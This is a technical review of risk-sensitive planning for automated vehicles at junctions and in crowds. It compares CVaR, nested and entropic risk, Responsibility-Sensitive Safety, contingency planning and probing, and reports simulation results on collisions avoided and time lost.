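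No fixed crash penalty can make the planner wait when the share is uncertain and go when it is known if the overall risk is the same in both cases. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) make this distinction in *RACER*, a study of how a tenth-scale off-road car can learn to drive fast without crashing too often. They accept that a larger penalty can deal with chance, but argue that caution about ignorance needs a risk criterion.

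Their own method separates the two less cleanly. They train several networks to predict returns, pool the predictions and take the CVaR of the pooled distribution. They prove that this is never higher than the average of the networks' separate CVaRs, and any gap is the extra caution that disagreement adds. At the junction, pooling the 30% and 70% estimates at α = 0.7 gives 37, the same as the average of their separate CVaRs. At α = 0.05, the pooled score is −780 and the average of the separate scores is −714. So whether disagreement makes the planner more cautious depends on α and on where the collision probabilities lie.

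### Rules that a sensible criterion should follow

Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for risk criteria in robotics, most of them taken from finance. They imagine a regulator that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. A criterion is sensible if it leads to sensible deposits. All costs therefore have to be expressed in money, which is hard to do for a planner whose points were chosen by trial and error.

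| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | An option that never costs more than another isn't riskier | Penalising variance or standard deviation |
| Translation invariance | A fixed extra cost raises the risk by that amount | Caution that changes when every option takes a second longer |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling all costs doubles the risk | Entropic risk with a fixed θ |
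| Subadditivity | Two costs together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks | Value at risk |
| Comonotone additivity | Costs that always rise and fall together don't offset each other | Penalising only the spread on the bad side of the average |
| Law invariance | Options with the same distribution of costs are equally risky | Treating equal risks differently because of their causes |

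The first axiom seems hard to reject. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations with another that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but adding the variance to the average gives 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a planner that minimised this sum would choose the second. Adding the standard deviation instead leads to the same mistake, with scores of 3.62 and 3.58. Both criteria penalise the first controller for its lower cost in one situation because that increases the spread. Majumdar and Pavone say that the mean-variance criterion fails every axiom except law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a fixed cost doesn't change the variance.

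Positive homogeneity means the choice of units shouldn't matter. If a designer divided all the points at the junction by ten and left θ at 0.001, entropic risk would give going a score of 5.4 and waiting a score of 5. The vehicle would now go, although nothing about the junction had changed.

Subadditivity matters for chance constraints, which are closely related to value at risk. A single crossing with a 4% collision risk meets a 5% limit, but two independent crossings have a combined risk of almost 8% and fail it. Over 20 crossings, the risk is about 56%. Meeting the limit on each manoeuvre therefore does little to ensure that a whole trip is safe. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee of banking regulators replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

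CVaR, the plain average and the worst case satisfy all six axioms. So does any weighted average of CVaRs with different values of α, and Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem showing that no other criterion does. The designer still has a lot of choice, because criteria that satisfy the axioms can give going any score from 56 to −1,000, depending on α. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the criterion from how people judge risk in the same kind of task.

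Law invariance is more debatable at a junction. In the example, the 4% collision risk comes entirely from aggressive drivers. If every driver posed a 4% risk instead, the returns would have the same distribution, so the axiom would require the same score. CVaR applied to driving styles gives 37 for the first case and 56 for the second at α = 0.7. There is good reason to score them differently, because a mistake about the share of aggressive drivers affects only the first. Majumdar and Pavone accept that some applications may need different axioms, but they have doubts about subadditivity and comonotone additivity, not law invariance.

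### Plans that the planner later abandons

A vehicle decides again several times a second, and CVaR can lead it to make a plan and then drop it. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1. A first move has a 90% chance of returning 2 and a 10% chance of leading to a second choice. That choice is between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of returning 1 and a 10% chance of returning −2. At a junction, the vehicle might face the second choice if it edged forward and the other driver did not slow down.

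Before the first move, the plan is to take the gamble. The worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the second choice arises, and the gamble averages 0.7 there, compared with 0 for the safe option. But once the second choice arises, the planner evaluates the worst 10% of the gamble alone, which is −2, and switches to the safe option, even though nothing has happened that the original plan didn't allow for.

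Researchers call this time inconsistency. A risk-neutral planner doesn't have the problem because it compares the same averages before and after the first move, so a larger crash penalty can't reproduce this behaviour either. In traffic, abandoning a plan partway may be worse than following either plan throughout, since the vehicle could stop with its front end in the other lane.

Bernhard and colleagues warn that their planner may be inconsistent in this way. It learns the distribution of returns while acting risk-neutrally, and uses CVaR only when it drives. At each step, it therefore evaluates an action as if it would be risk-neutral from then on, although it will apply CVaR again 0.2 seconds later. They accept this because it lets them change α to suit the traffic without retraining the planner.

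One solution is to commit to the planner's initial risk attitude. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the planner would raise α from 0.1 to 1 when the second choice arose, because it was already in the worst 10% of outcomes. It would then take the gamble as planned. However, this makes the vehicle less cautious just after something has gone wrong, which would be hard to explain to a passenger.

Another solution, which Majumdar and Pavone favour, is to apply CVaR at every step to the next step's CVaR:

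score = R₁ + CVaR(R₂ + CVaR(R₃ + …))

This nested criterion is consistent over time but can be much more cautious. Suppose the planner at the junction first learns the driver's style and then whether there is a collision. Applying CVaR at α = 0.7 to both stages divides the collision probability by 0.7 twice, so going is worth 10 instead of 37. If a collision required bad luck at each of ten steps, the nested criterion could multiply its probability by as much as 35. A planner that updates more often can therefore be more cautious with the same α.

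Gagne and Dayan compared the three methods in a simulated grid, where a character gains 3 for reaching the goal, loses 2 for giving up and loses 15 for falling into lava. At α = 0.18, the planner that kept its original risk attitude always headed for the goal. The planner that reapplied ordinary CVaR at each step set off towards the goal but turned back if it slipped closer to the lava. The nested planner gave up immediately. At much higher or lower values of α, the three behaved more alike.

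The nested criterion is also hard to interpret. Lamarre and Kelly say it is unclear how risk-averse a plan becomes when many CVaRs are compounded, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) makes a similar criticism. Nested CVaR can even give different scores to plans with identical distributions of total reward. In an example from *RA-PbRL* (2024), two such plans both have an ordinary CVaR of 0.41 but nested CVaRs of 0.33 and 0.36.

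No version of CVaR avoids this trade-off. Shapiro and Li report that, among criteria that satisfy law invariance and the first four axioms, only the average and the worst case give the same result whether the planner applies them once or step by step. Entropic risk also gives the same result both ways, but it falls outside that group because it fails positive homogeneity. Lamarre and Kelly note that researchers were using it to plan step by step in the early 1970s.

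Shapiro and Li also show that consistency depends on how the planner judges risk at later stages. For a wide range of plans, they can construct later criteria under which the original plan remains optimal. This makes inconsistency look less like irrationality, but it doesn't show which later criterion a designer should use for a car already halfway into a junction.

### Worst-case planning with reasonable assumptions

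Worst-case planning doesn't use probabilities, so a wrong estimate of the share of aggressive drivers can't affect its decisions. The difficulty is deciding which behaviours count as possible. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by others in the middle of a highway, which could do nothing to avoid a crash if they all closed in.

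They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, and proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). An RSS planner prepares for the worst behaviour that it can reasonably expect from others, not the worst that is physically possible. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

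1. Keep far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front.
2. Don't move dangerously close in front of another car.
3. Don't force other drivers to give way.
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so safely.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because test driving provides weak evidence. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of testing to show that a car causes no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving, and that the testing would have to restart after each change to the planning software.

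Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how such a proof works. Each rule consists of a condition that the vehicle can check immediately and a response that keeps it safe if it starts while the condition still holds. For a car following another, the condition is that the gap must be greater than

v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car in front brakes at up to B. The car behind takes a time ρ to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder.

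Hasuo gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. With these values, two cars travelling at 36 km/h must be about 10.9 metres apart. Lowering B to 6 m/s² would reduce the gap to 8.8 metres, but the proof would no longer hold if the car in front braked at 8 m/s². With no limit on B, the car behind would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still and keep a gap of 17.1 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

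On a plain reading of the third rule, the vehicle in the junction example should wait until the oncoming driver gives way or until it could cross safely even if that driver didn't. It shouldn't turn just because the driver will probably yield, so the share of aggressive drivers makes no difference. This helps if the planner's estimate of that share is poor, but it can waste time in a city where nearly everyone yields.

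RSS's assumptions about other drivers can also be too optimistic. In Bernhard and colleagues' simulation, an aggressive driver does not brake even for a vehicle already in the lane. This breaks the fifth rule, so a proof that relies on everyone following the rules doesn't cover that driver. Hasuo accepts that RSS can't prevent every accident, particularly among human drivers, but argues that it can still establish who is liable by identifying who broke the rules. This would help a manufacturer show that its car wasn't at fault, but it wouldn't reduce the harm to the people in the cars.

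Assumptions that are too strict can make a car block traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would happen in most countries if a car could change lanes only when nobody else had to adjust their speed, so they reject that rule. The responses may also be harsh, and Hasuo notes that they can reduce comfort and fuel efficiency, so a vehicle should avoid having to use them often.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an attempt to separate acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving, and argues that the distinction depends on what a society accepts. Translating the rules into formal logic exposed ambiguities in them. A proof can show that a car is safe if other drivers behave reasonably, but people still have to decide what counts as reasonable, and the answer may differ between cities.

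## Planning models in which other drivers react and reveal their style

The risk criteria in the junction example take the other driver's behaviour as given. But real drivers respond to what the vehicle does, and their responses show what kind of drivers they are. Some roboticists therefore argue that a planner should model these reactions and learn from them. A planner that only hedges against everything others might do may find no safe action.

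### The freezing robot problem

This argument comes from research on robots in crowds, where Trautman and Krause described the "freezing robot problem" in 2010. Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, although a usable path generally exists.

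One cause is that when the robot predicts each person's path separately, the area where that person might be grows the further ahead it looks. Within a few seconds, these areas can overlap and block every path. Several research groups tried to solve this by predicting each person's path more accurately or by limiting how fast the uncertainty could grow.

Trautman argues that this can't be a complete solution. Even with perfect predictions of where everyone would walk, a robot would find no gap between people approaching shoulder to shoulder. It would go around them, although they might have moved apart if it had kept going. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while moving to make way for people.

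Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, present the argument formally:

expected cost of the best plan ≥ average over possible futures of [cost of the best path if that future were known]

If every path is bad even when the robot knows the future, better prediction can't help. The solution is to account for how the robot's own movement changes what other people do. Similarly, at a junction with a steady stream of oncoming cars seven metres apart, a planner that treats their speeds as fixed will never find a gap, however accurate its predictions are.

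Trautman's remedy is to treat the robot as another member of the crowd and predict everyone's paths together, assuming that they all try to avoid each other. A simpler approach would be to predict how people will respond to each path the robot might take, but a vehicle that expected every driver to brake for it would always go. Trautman and Patel reject this approach because it implies that the robot can control the crowd, which would make it "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous.

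Trautman collected data on 488 robot runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A run counted as unsafe if the robot could not get through the crowd without a collision. According to Trautman and Patel's figures, a planner that predicted people's movements separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for a planner that predicted them jointly.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit because the first planner faced denser crowds. About 46% of its runs were in the four densest groups, compared with 19% for the joint planner. If the joint planner had faced the same mix of crowds and kept its own failure rate in each group, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. That is still half the first planner's rate, although some groups contain only a few runs. In the two densest groups, both planners nearly always failed.

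These results support modelling reactions, but they don't show how much room a driver will make for a car. Unlike a pedestrian, a car travelling at 36 km/h can't stop or move aside almost immediately.

### When a larger safety margin doesn't help

A planner can allow for prediction errors by treating other road users as larger than they are. In *Probabilistic Trajectory Planning for Static and Interaction-aware Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance*, Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme (2023) tested this with MADER, an existing planner that surrounds each predicted position with an "uncertainty box". They varied the size of the box and simulated 250 random environments for each setting. In each simulation, a robot 10 to 20 cm across moved in three dimensions through a forest with 15 moving obstacles.

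| Size of uncertainty box | Deadlocks | Collisions | Reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 12% | 25% | 74% |
| 0.5 m | 19% | 27% | 67% |
| 1 m | 28% | 28% | 62% |
| 2 m | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| 3 m | 72% | 30% | 22% |

Deadlock means the robot never reached its goal, and a run could include a deadlock and a collision. Larger boxes pushed the robot further from its intended route, where it was more likely to get stuck among the trees. The small rise in collisions could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra caution reduced them.

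Moderate margins can still reduce collisions. Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme also tested their own planner with noisy sensors, 50 moving obstacles and no trees. It collided in 34% of runs with no margin, 18% with a margin of 0.5 metres and 94% with a margin of 4 metres.

In another test, they changed how strongly the obstacles moved away from the robot. Collisions fell from 10% of runs when the obstacles didn't react to 1% when they reacted most strongly. The simulation had no lanes, traffic rules or human drivers, so the percentages don't carry over to roads. But the test shows that a planner's safety record can depend heavily on how much others avoid the robot.

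### One misjudgement behind both errors

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that a robot can be either over-cautious or over-aggressive because it misjudges how willing people are to make room. They call this a pacing mismatch, and it can happen even when there is plenty of space. One of their examples of over-caution is an automated vehicle creeping across an intersection.

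They illustrate the idea with a simulated robot and a pedestrian who approach a doorway from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both. Each has a preferred path and some flexibility, which is their willingness to depart from that path. Sun and colleagues compared three planners:

- **Predict, then plan:** The planner expects the pedestrian to walk straight through without making room, so the robot dodges unnecessarily.
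- **Plan both paths together with fixed flexibility:** The planner assumes that the pedestrian is as flexible at the door as in the open room. It predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then rush through the gap, and it plans a similarly aggressive path for the robot.
- **Let flexibility change:** The planner expects both to adjust as they get closer, and they pass through the door together.

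At a junction, a driver 60 metres away might ease off to let a car pull out, but the same driver might refuse at 15 metres, when yielding would require hard braking. A planner that relies on the earlier willingness could pull out too late, while one that assumes the driver was never willing could miss an easy opportunity to go.

Sun and colleagues say that solving the problem requires modelling these changes. Their evidence is a single case, which they call anecdotal, so it shows that the two errors can share a cause but not how often they do.

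### What it is worth to know the driver's style

In the first junction example, a planner that knew the driver's style would average 75 points instead of 56. The difference of 19 points is the value of information, which is the most the planner should give up to learn the style before it decides. At 25 points per second, it is worth watching for up to 0.76 seconds. In the example with a collision penalty of 10,000, the value was 45 points, or 1.8 seconds.

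Those figures assume that watching reveals the driver's style with certainty. If instead 60% of passive drivers and 20% of aggressive drivers ease off while the planner watches, the best policy is to go when the driver eases off and wait otherwise. This policy averages about 61 points, so the observation is worth only 5 points, or a fifth of a second.

The observation would still cut collisions from 4% of crossings to 0.8%. With the original penalty of 1,000, this adds 35 points but the extra waiting subtracts 30, so the observation is worth 5 points. Its value rises with the penalty, to about 10 points at 1,150. Above that, the planner would wait if it had no observation, so there are fewer collisions to prevent and the value falls. The value reaches zero at a penalty of about 2,400, because the planner would then wait even if the driver eased off.

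The gap also has to stay open while the planner watches. At 36 km/h, a seven-metre gap passes in 0.7 seconds, so a planner that watched for 0.76 seconds would miss it.

### One first move and several continuations

A vehicle can often learn about another driver as it moves. Contingency planning makes use of this by planning one shared first move and a separate continuation for each thing the other driver may do. Each continuation has to be safe only for the action it covers, whereas an ordinary cautious planner looks for a single path that is safe in every case, which at a junction often means braking.

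Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, describe a planner that works as follows:

1. It lists what the other driver may do and starts with an equal belief in each possibility.
2. It generates many short first moves, which end at a chosen branching time. It discards any that are too risky when all the possibilities are taken into account.
3. From the end of each first move, it generates continuations for each possibility. A continuation only has to be safe if the other driver does that particular thing. The planner keeps the cheapest one for each possibility.
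4. It calculates the total cost of each plan and chooses the lowest.
5. The vehicle carries out the first step, observes the other driver, updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule and plans again.

The total cost is

cost of first move + Σ belief in behaviour i × cost of continuation i

At the junction, the shared first move could be to roll slowly towards the oncoming lane. If this revealed the other driver's style and delayed the crossing by half a second, the plan would average 75 − 12.5 = 62.5 points, compared with 56 for going immediately and 50 for waiting.

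The main weakness is assuming that the vehicle will know the other driver's intention by the branching time. If the planner sets that time too early, it may choose a first move that leaves no safe option if the intention is still unclear. If it sets the time at the end of the plan, the plan has no separate continuations and the benefit disappears. In Mustafa and colleagues' tests, the highest recorded risk rose as the branching time got shorter. At two seconds or less, the planner could not always stay within its risk limit, and when it couldn't, it used the least risky path available.

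They tested the planner in 100 simulated runs at a T-junction with two other cars, using a branching time of 2.4 seconds.

| Planner | Distance covered | Closest distance to another car | Maximum acceleration | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACP | 91.3 m | 1.58 m | 2.9 m/s² | 0% |
| RACP without belief updates | 85.6 m | 1.94 m | 3.0 m/s² | 0% |
| One path that is safe in every case | 83.2 m | 2.08 m | 1.2 m/s² | 0% |
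| One path for the most likely case | 96.6 m | 1.06 m | 1.4 m/s² | 3.9% |

RACP covered about 10% more distance than the planner with a single safe path because it delayed braking until it had more information. As a result, it sometimes braked harder and stopped closer to the other cars.

In a highway overtaking test with 30 starting positions, RACP took 3.8 seconds on average. A rival planner with branches took 4.7 seconds, and the planner with a single safe path never completed the manoeuvre. Planning only for the most likely case took 3.7 seconds but had a collision rate of 2.7%.

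The safety results are less certain than they appear in the table. Even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The collision rates of 2.74% and 3.94% can't be shares of 30 and 100 runs, so they presumably measure something else.

The overtaking test also favoured the planner. The simulated driver tended to choose the action least likely to cause a collision, and the planner used the same model to predict that driver. Mustafa and colleagues criticise the rival planner for braking during the lane change and relying on the other car to yield, which could cause a crash if the other driver reacted late. In the run they describe in detail, their own vehicle also completed the manoeuvre only after the other car slowed down.

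Zhang and colleagues add caution about the beliefs themselves. Their planner uses the same first half-second of a five-second plan for every combination of other drivers' behaviour, then applies CVaR to the continuations, which gives the worst ones more weight. With four equally likely combinations and α = 0.6, for example, the two worst get weights of 42% each instead of 25%, the third gets 17% and the best gets nothing.

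In one crossing that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the vehicle slowed down because another car might not yield, although that car was going to. The longer the vehicle had to wait to learn the other drivers' intentions, the more cautiously it drove. The planner found a solution from at least 99.8% of 500 starting positions in each of two scenarios, usually in well under a tenth of a second. These results show that the method is fast enough to use, but they don't show that it makes driving safer, because Zhang and colleagues report no collision rates.

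### Moving in order to learn

A vehicle can also choose a movement because it will make the other driver's style easier to recognise, which researchers call probing. When the cars are far apart, passive and aggressive drivers may behave the same way. If the vehicle edges forward, a passive driver may ease off while an aggressive one keeps going.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, present a controller that decides how much to probe. It represents the driver's style as a number, with a best estimate and a variance that measures how unsure it is. It converts the variance into a score called clarity:

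clarity = 1 / (1 + variance)

Clarity is close to 0 when the controller knows very little and reaches 1 when it is certain. The controller adds a penalty for low clarity to the cost of each plan, which makes informative movements more attractive. It also requires a larger safety margin when it is unsure:

CVaR of the distance margin ≥ basic margin + κ × variance

Here CVaR covers the worst 5% of outcomes, and κ sets how much extra margin the uncertainty requires. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the extra margin shrinks by three-quarters. The reward for probing also shrinks, so the vehicle gradually stops testing the driver and concentrates on crossing. The controller can still choose a plan that falls short of the safety margin, but it incurs a penalty for doing so.

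Wang and colleagues simulated 500 runs for each of five planners in two settings. At an intersection without traffic lights, their controller succeeded in 93.2% of runs and collided in 1.4%. A planner that used CVaR but didn't try to learn the other driver's style succeeded in 82.6% and collided in 3.8%.

The advantage over other planners that seek information is less clear. Two of them collided in 1.6% of runs (eight collisions, compared with seven for the new controller), and a third collided in 3.2%. One of the planners with eight collisions also crossed about a second faster than the new controller, even though Wang and colleagues used its published settings instead of tuning it for their test.

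They then compared four versions of their own controller in a separate set of 2,880 runs.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probes without an adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Probes with an adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

The version with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions. The full controller saved about 2.3 seconds per run by comparison but collided 0.4 percentage points more often, or one extra collision for every 570 seconds saved. This is more cautious than the 44 seconds implied by Bernhard and colleagues' rewards, but much less cautious than the 630 hours calculated earlier from official values. By the official values, the fixed margin is the better choice, although about 13% of its runs ended in neither success nor a collision,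 compared with 6% for the full controller. The difference in collisions may be due to chance, since it comes to about three collisions if the four versions had equal shares of the runs.

A more fundamental problem is that the controller's variance can fall, and its safety margin can shrink, even when a driver doesn't fit the model. The variance depends mainly on how informative the controller predicts its observations will be, not on whether the driver behaves as predicted. Wang and colleagues' analysis assumes that the variance correctly reflects the size of the errors and that each driver's style stays fixed during the encounter. Their tests involved only two vehicles at a time.

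Probing also affects the other driver. A car creeping at 2 m/s can stop in half a metre with moderate braking, but the approaching driver doesn't know that it will. They might brake sharply and be hit from behind, or swerve. Their reaction may also reflect surprise more than driving style, in which case the probe has created a hazard and provided little information. At a minimum, a probe should leave the vehicle able to stop safely if the other driver does nothing.

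### Estimating how much risk a driver accepts

A planner can also estimate the other driver's attitude to risk. In *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe a driver for five seconds and score their aggressiveness from behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and changing lanes. They then use a linear formula to convert the score into the entropic risk parameter θ. In their tests, θ ranges from −5 for a driver who seeks risk to +5 for one who avoids it.

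The planner uses these values to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan. In simulated highway merges, cautious drivers generally yielded to aggressive ones. Chandra and colleagues showed 27 people two of the resulting drives, and 26 picked out the aggressive driver.

They argue that a vehicle that treats everyone as neutral may get too close to an aggressive driver, or end up in a brief standoff with a cautious one while each waits for the other to move. In their simulations, however, the neutral assumption changed the minimum distance between the cars by at most about 4 cm, or 10%. They describe their method as safer but don't report collisions. They used one simulator to measure how people drove and another to plan the merge, so no person was reacting to the vehicle in real time.

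The method assumes that aggressive driving reflects a taste for risk. But a driver might speed because they are in a hurry or have misjudged a gap, and they might respond differently if the vehicle pulled out. Behaviour on a highway may also be a poor guide to whether someone will yield at a junction.

### Why a vehicle that always yields may be exploited

A planner that identifies aggressive drivers and yields to them may avoid collisions, but it also rewards aggression. If the human driver values outcomes as the vehicle does in the first junction example, and the vehicle always yields, the human does better by never yielding.

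If the vehicle sometimes goes anyway and causes a crash, the human faces the same trade-off as the planner did, and does better by yielding when the chance of a crash is above about 4.5%. This threshold is lower for people who dislike crashes more. With the penalty of 57 million points calculated earlier, it is about one in a million.

Game theorists call this kind of contest "chicken". In a sequential version, both sides decide at each step of their approach whether to slow down. If the human knows that the vehicle will yield at the last safe moment, they have no reason to slow down then, and therefore no reason to slow down earlier. The vehicle thus gains nothing by waiting to yield.

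Millard-Ball (2018) applies similar reasoning to pedestrians in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. If automated vehicles are reliably cautious, pedestrians can step out in front of them with little fear, and the vehicles may move slowly in busy areas. Unlike Trautman's crowd, which makes room for a robot, these pedestrians react by getting in the vehicle's way. Modelling people's reactions is therefore not enough by itself to establish whether they will cooperate.

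The argument that people will exploit automated vehicles assumes that they recognise the vehicle as automated, know that it will yield, and trust it to see them and stop in time. It also assumes that they care more about saving time than about courtesy, traffic law or the small chance that the vehicle fails. These assumptions seem more likely to hold for someone who meets the same robotaxis every day than for a visitor who has never seen one. Studies of real encounters are needed to test whether people behave this way.

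Whether other drivers are exploiting a vehicle's caution depends partly on who has right of way. An oncoming driver who refuses to slow for a left-turning vehicle is using their own priority. The argument that drivers exploit caution is stronger when the vehicle has priority and others go first anyway.

Even then, the vehicle can move off promptly when it has priority and still brake if someone fails to yield. It doesn't need a programmed chance of crashing into people, which would be very hard to defend. Moving off promptly shows others that the vehicle is about to go, but it won't deter a person who is certain that it will always stop.

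## Simulation experiments on collisions avoided and time lost

Simulation can show what a cautious planner gains and gives up, because researchers can change how the planner treats risk and keep everything else the same. Bernhard and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the junction problem, and the worked examples above use its rewards.

### One junction and four turns

The vehicle started from rest at a T-junction and turned into traffic that had right of way. The four tasks were a right turn with up to two other cars, a left turn with up to two, a left turn with up to four, and a right turn into a platoon (a line of cars following one another). The other drivers were passive in about half the runs and aggressive in the rest.

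The planners were neural networks that learned by trial and error from 100,000 starting situations for each task. The simplest, a deep Q-network, learned the average return of each action. Another network learned 200 numbers for each action, which together describe the distribution of its returns. Bernhard and colleagues built two planners from this second network. The risk-neutral planner averaged all 200 numbers, while the CVaR planner averaged only the lowest 140 (α = 0.7). Both planners used the same learned distributions and differed only in how they chose actions.

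Each planner then drove 10,000 test runs of each task. Averaged over the four tasks, the results were as follows.

| Planner | Collisions | Time-outs | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 6.98% | 24.75% | 7.45 s |
| Return distribution, risk-neutral | 1.68% | 0% | 5.16 s |
| Return distribution, CVaR | 0.70% | 0% | 6.19 s |

CVaR prevented more than half of the collisions and added about a second to the average crossing. Almost all of that second came from one of the four tasks.

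| Task | Collisions, risk-neutral | Collisions, CVaR | Time, risk-neutral | Time, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, up to four cars | 2.06% | 1.08% | 5.34 s | 5.43 s |
| Left turn, up to two cars | 0.61% | 0.08% | 4.76 s | 4.84 s |
| Right turn, up to two cars | 2.90% | 1.64% | 3.57 s | 3.67 s |
| Right turn into a platoon | 1.15% | 0% | 6.98 s | 10.83 s |

The platoon task accounted for about 93% of the added delay because the CVaR planner waited much longer at the junction entrance. In the other tasks, its caution added a tenth of a second or less.

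Wang's criterion, which shifts probability towards bad outcomes, did about as well as CVaR in those three tasks. In the platoon task, the vehicle using it did not cross within the time limit in any of the 10,000 runs, although Bernhard and colleagues had chosen the settings of both criteria after roughly comparing average performance over all four tasks.

CVaR added 8 to 15 seconds of delay for each collision avoided in the three easier tasks, and about 335 seconds in the platoon task. The planner's rewards equate a collision with 44 seconds of delay, which makes the wait for the platoon excessive. The wait is easily justified under the official values used earlier, which equate an average collision with about 630 hours of delay.

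### How much of the gain was protection against learning errors

Losing only 8 to 15 seconds per collision avoided is suspiciously little. A risk-neutral planner is supposed to maximise average return, and the reward counts a collision as equal to 44 seconds of lost time, so it should have been this cautious without a risk criterion. In these three tasks, the CVaR planner achieved a higher average return than the risk-neutral planner, even allowing for the discount on future rewards. The network's estimates must have been too optimistic about some risky actions, and ignoring the best outcomes partly corrected the mistake.

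Another test by Bernhard and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained and tested the planners with aggressive drivers only, so there was no uncertainty about driving style. The simulated drivers also followed fixed rules, so their behaviour involved little randomness. CVaR still reduced collisions from 2.10% to 1.18% and added only 0.16 seconds. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imperfect learning.

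CVaR is useful if it makes up for such errors, but better training might remove some of them without losing time. The choice of inputs to the network mattered even more than the choice of risk criterion. In a preliminary test with one other car, Bernhard and colleagues described the scene to a deep Q-network in six ways. The collision rate was 1.4% when the network received its own car's state and the relative position and speed of the other car, and 31.9% when it received distance, direction, speed and time to collision.

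The deep Q-network in the main experiment collided in 7% of runs and ran out of time in 24.75%, although it had the same rewards as the other planners. The time-out rate would average 24.75% if the network timed out in 99% of runs of one of the four tasks and in none of the others. In that case, it collided in about 9% of runs of the other three tasks. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the time-outs to training that had settled on a poor solution. A vehicle that does not move may therefore be poorly trained rather than designed to be cautious.

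### Limiting how often the vehicle gets too close

In a later thesis, Bernhard took a different approach to the trade-off between safety and efficiency. Many planners keep a safety envelope, a region around the vehicle that must stay clear so that the vehicle can always avoid a crash. Human drivers in dense traffic don't always keep such distances, and an automated vehicle that does may brake abruptly. In Bernhard's example, an automated vehicle is turning left behind another car. The car in front brakes, the automated vehicle brakes hard to keep its distance, and an oncoming driver who didn't expect it to stop runs into it.

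Bernhard's planner may enter the envelope, but only for a set percentage of the time. It works in three stages:

1. The designer divides the range of possible human behaviour into several hypotheses, and the planner estimates which of them fits each driver.
2. The planner builds a tree of possible actions and responses, and looks first at the responses that would be worst for the vehicle.
3. It chooses among its own actions so that the expected share of time inside the envelope stays within the limit.

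This is a kind of chance constraint, applied to an event that is much more common than a collision. A planner can estimate the event's probability from far fewer simulated futures, and a designer can compare the limit with how people drive. Bernhard reports that the planner did better than existing interactive planners in simulated dense traffic. The thesis confines the idea to speeds below 50 km/h, where crashes are less severe.

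The time a vehicle spends violating the envelope is an imperfect measure of actual harm because it does not include the size of each violation. Two vehicles could each spend 5% of the time too close to other cars, but one that was too close by several metres would be more dangerous than one that was too close by a few centimetres.

### Planning for the worst case or for a tolerated risk

*Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2023) compared two controllers on a path that another road user was about to cross. The robust controller used no probabilities and considered the worst position and speed that the other road user could have within fixed bounds. The stochastic controller drew random samples of the other road user's position and speed, and kept the expected severity of a collision below a chosen tolerance. The 36 simulations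 covered three levels of uncertainty and six tolerances.

No run ended in a collision, which would have occurred at a distance of 3 metres between the centres of the two road users. The closest distances were:

| Uncertainty about the other road user | Robust | Stochastic, zero tolerance | Stochastic, highest tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.1 m | 3.3 m | 3.5 m |
| Medium | 14.7 m | 6.9 m | 3.4 m |
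| High | 20.3 m | 10.5 m | 3.5 m |

The robust controller kept the same distance at every tolerance tested, because the worst possible collision exceeded them all. When uncertainty was high, it made the vehicle reverse. Its accumulated deviation from the intended path and speed was 98.7, compared with 64.2 for the stochastic controller at zero tolerance and 35.7 at the highest tolerance.

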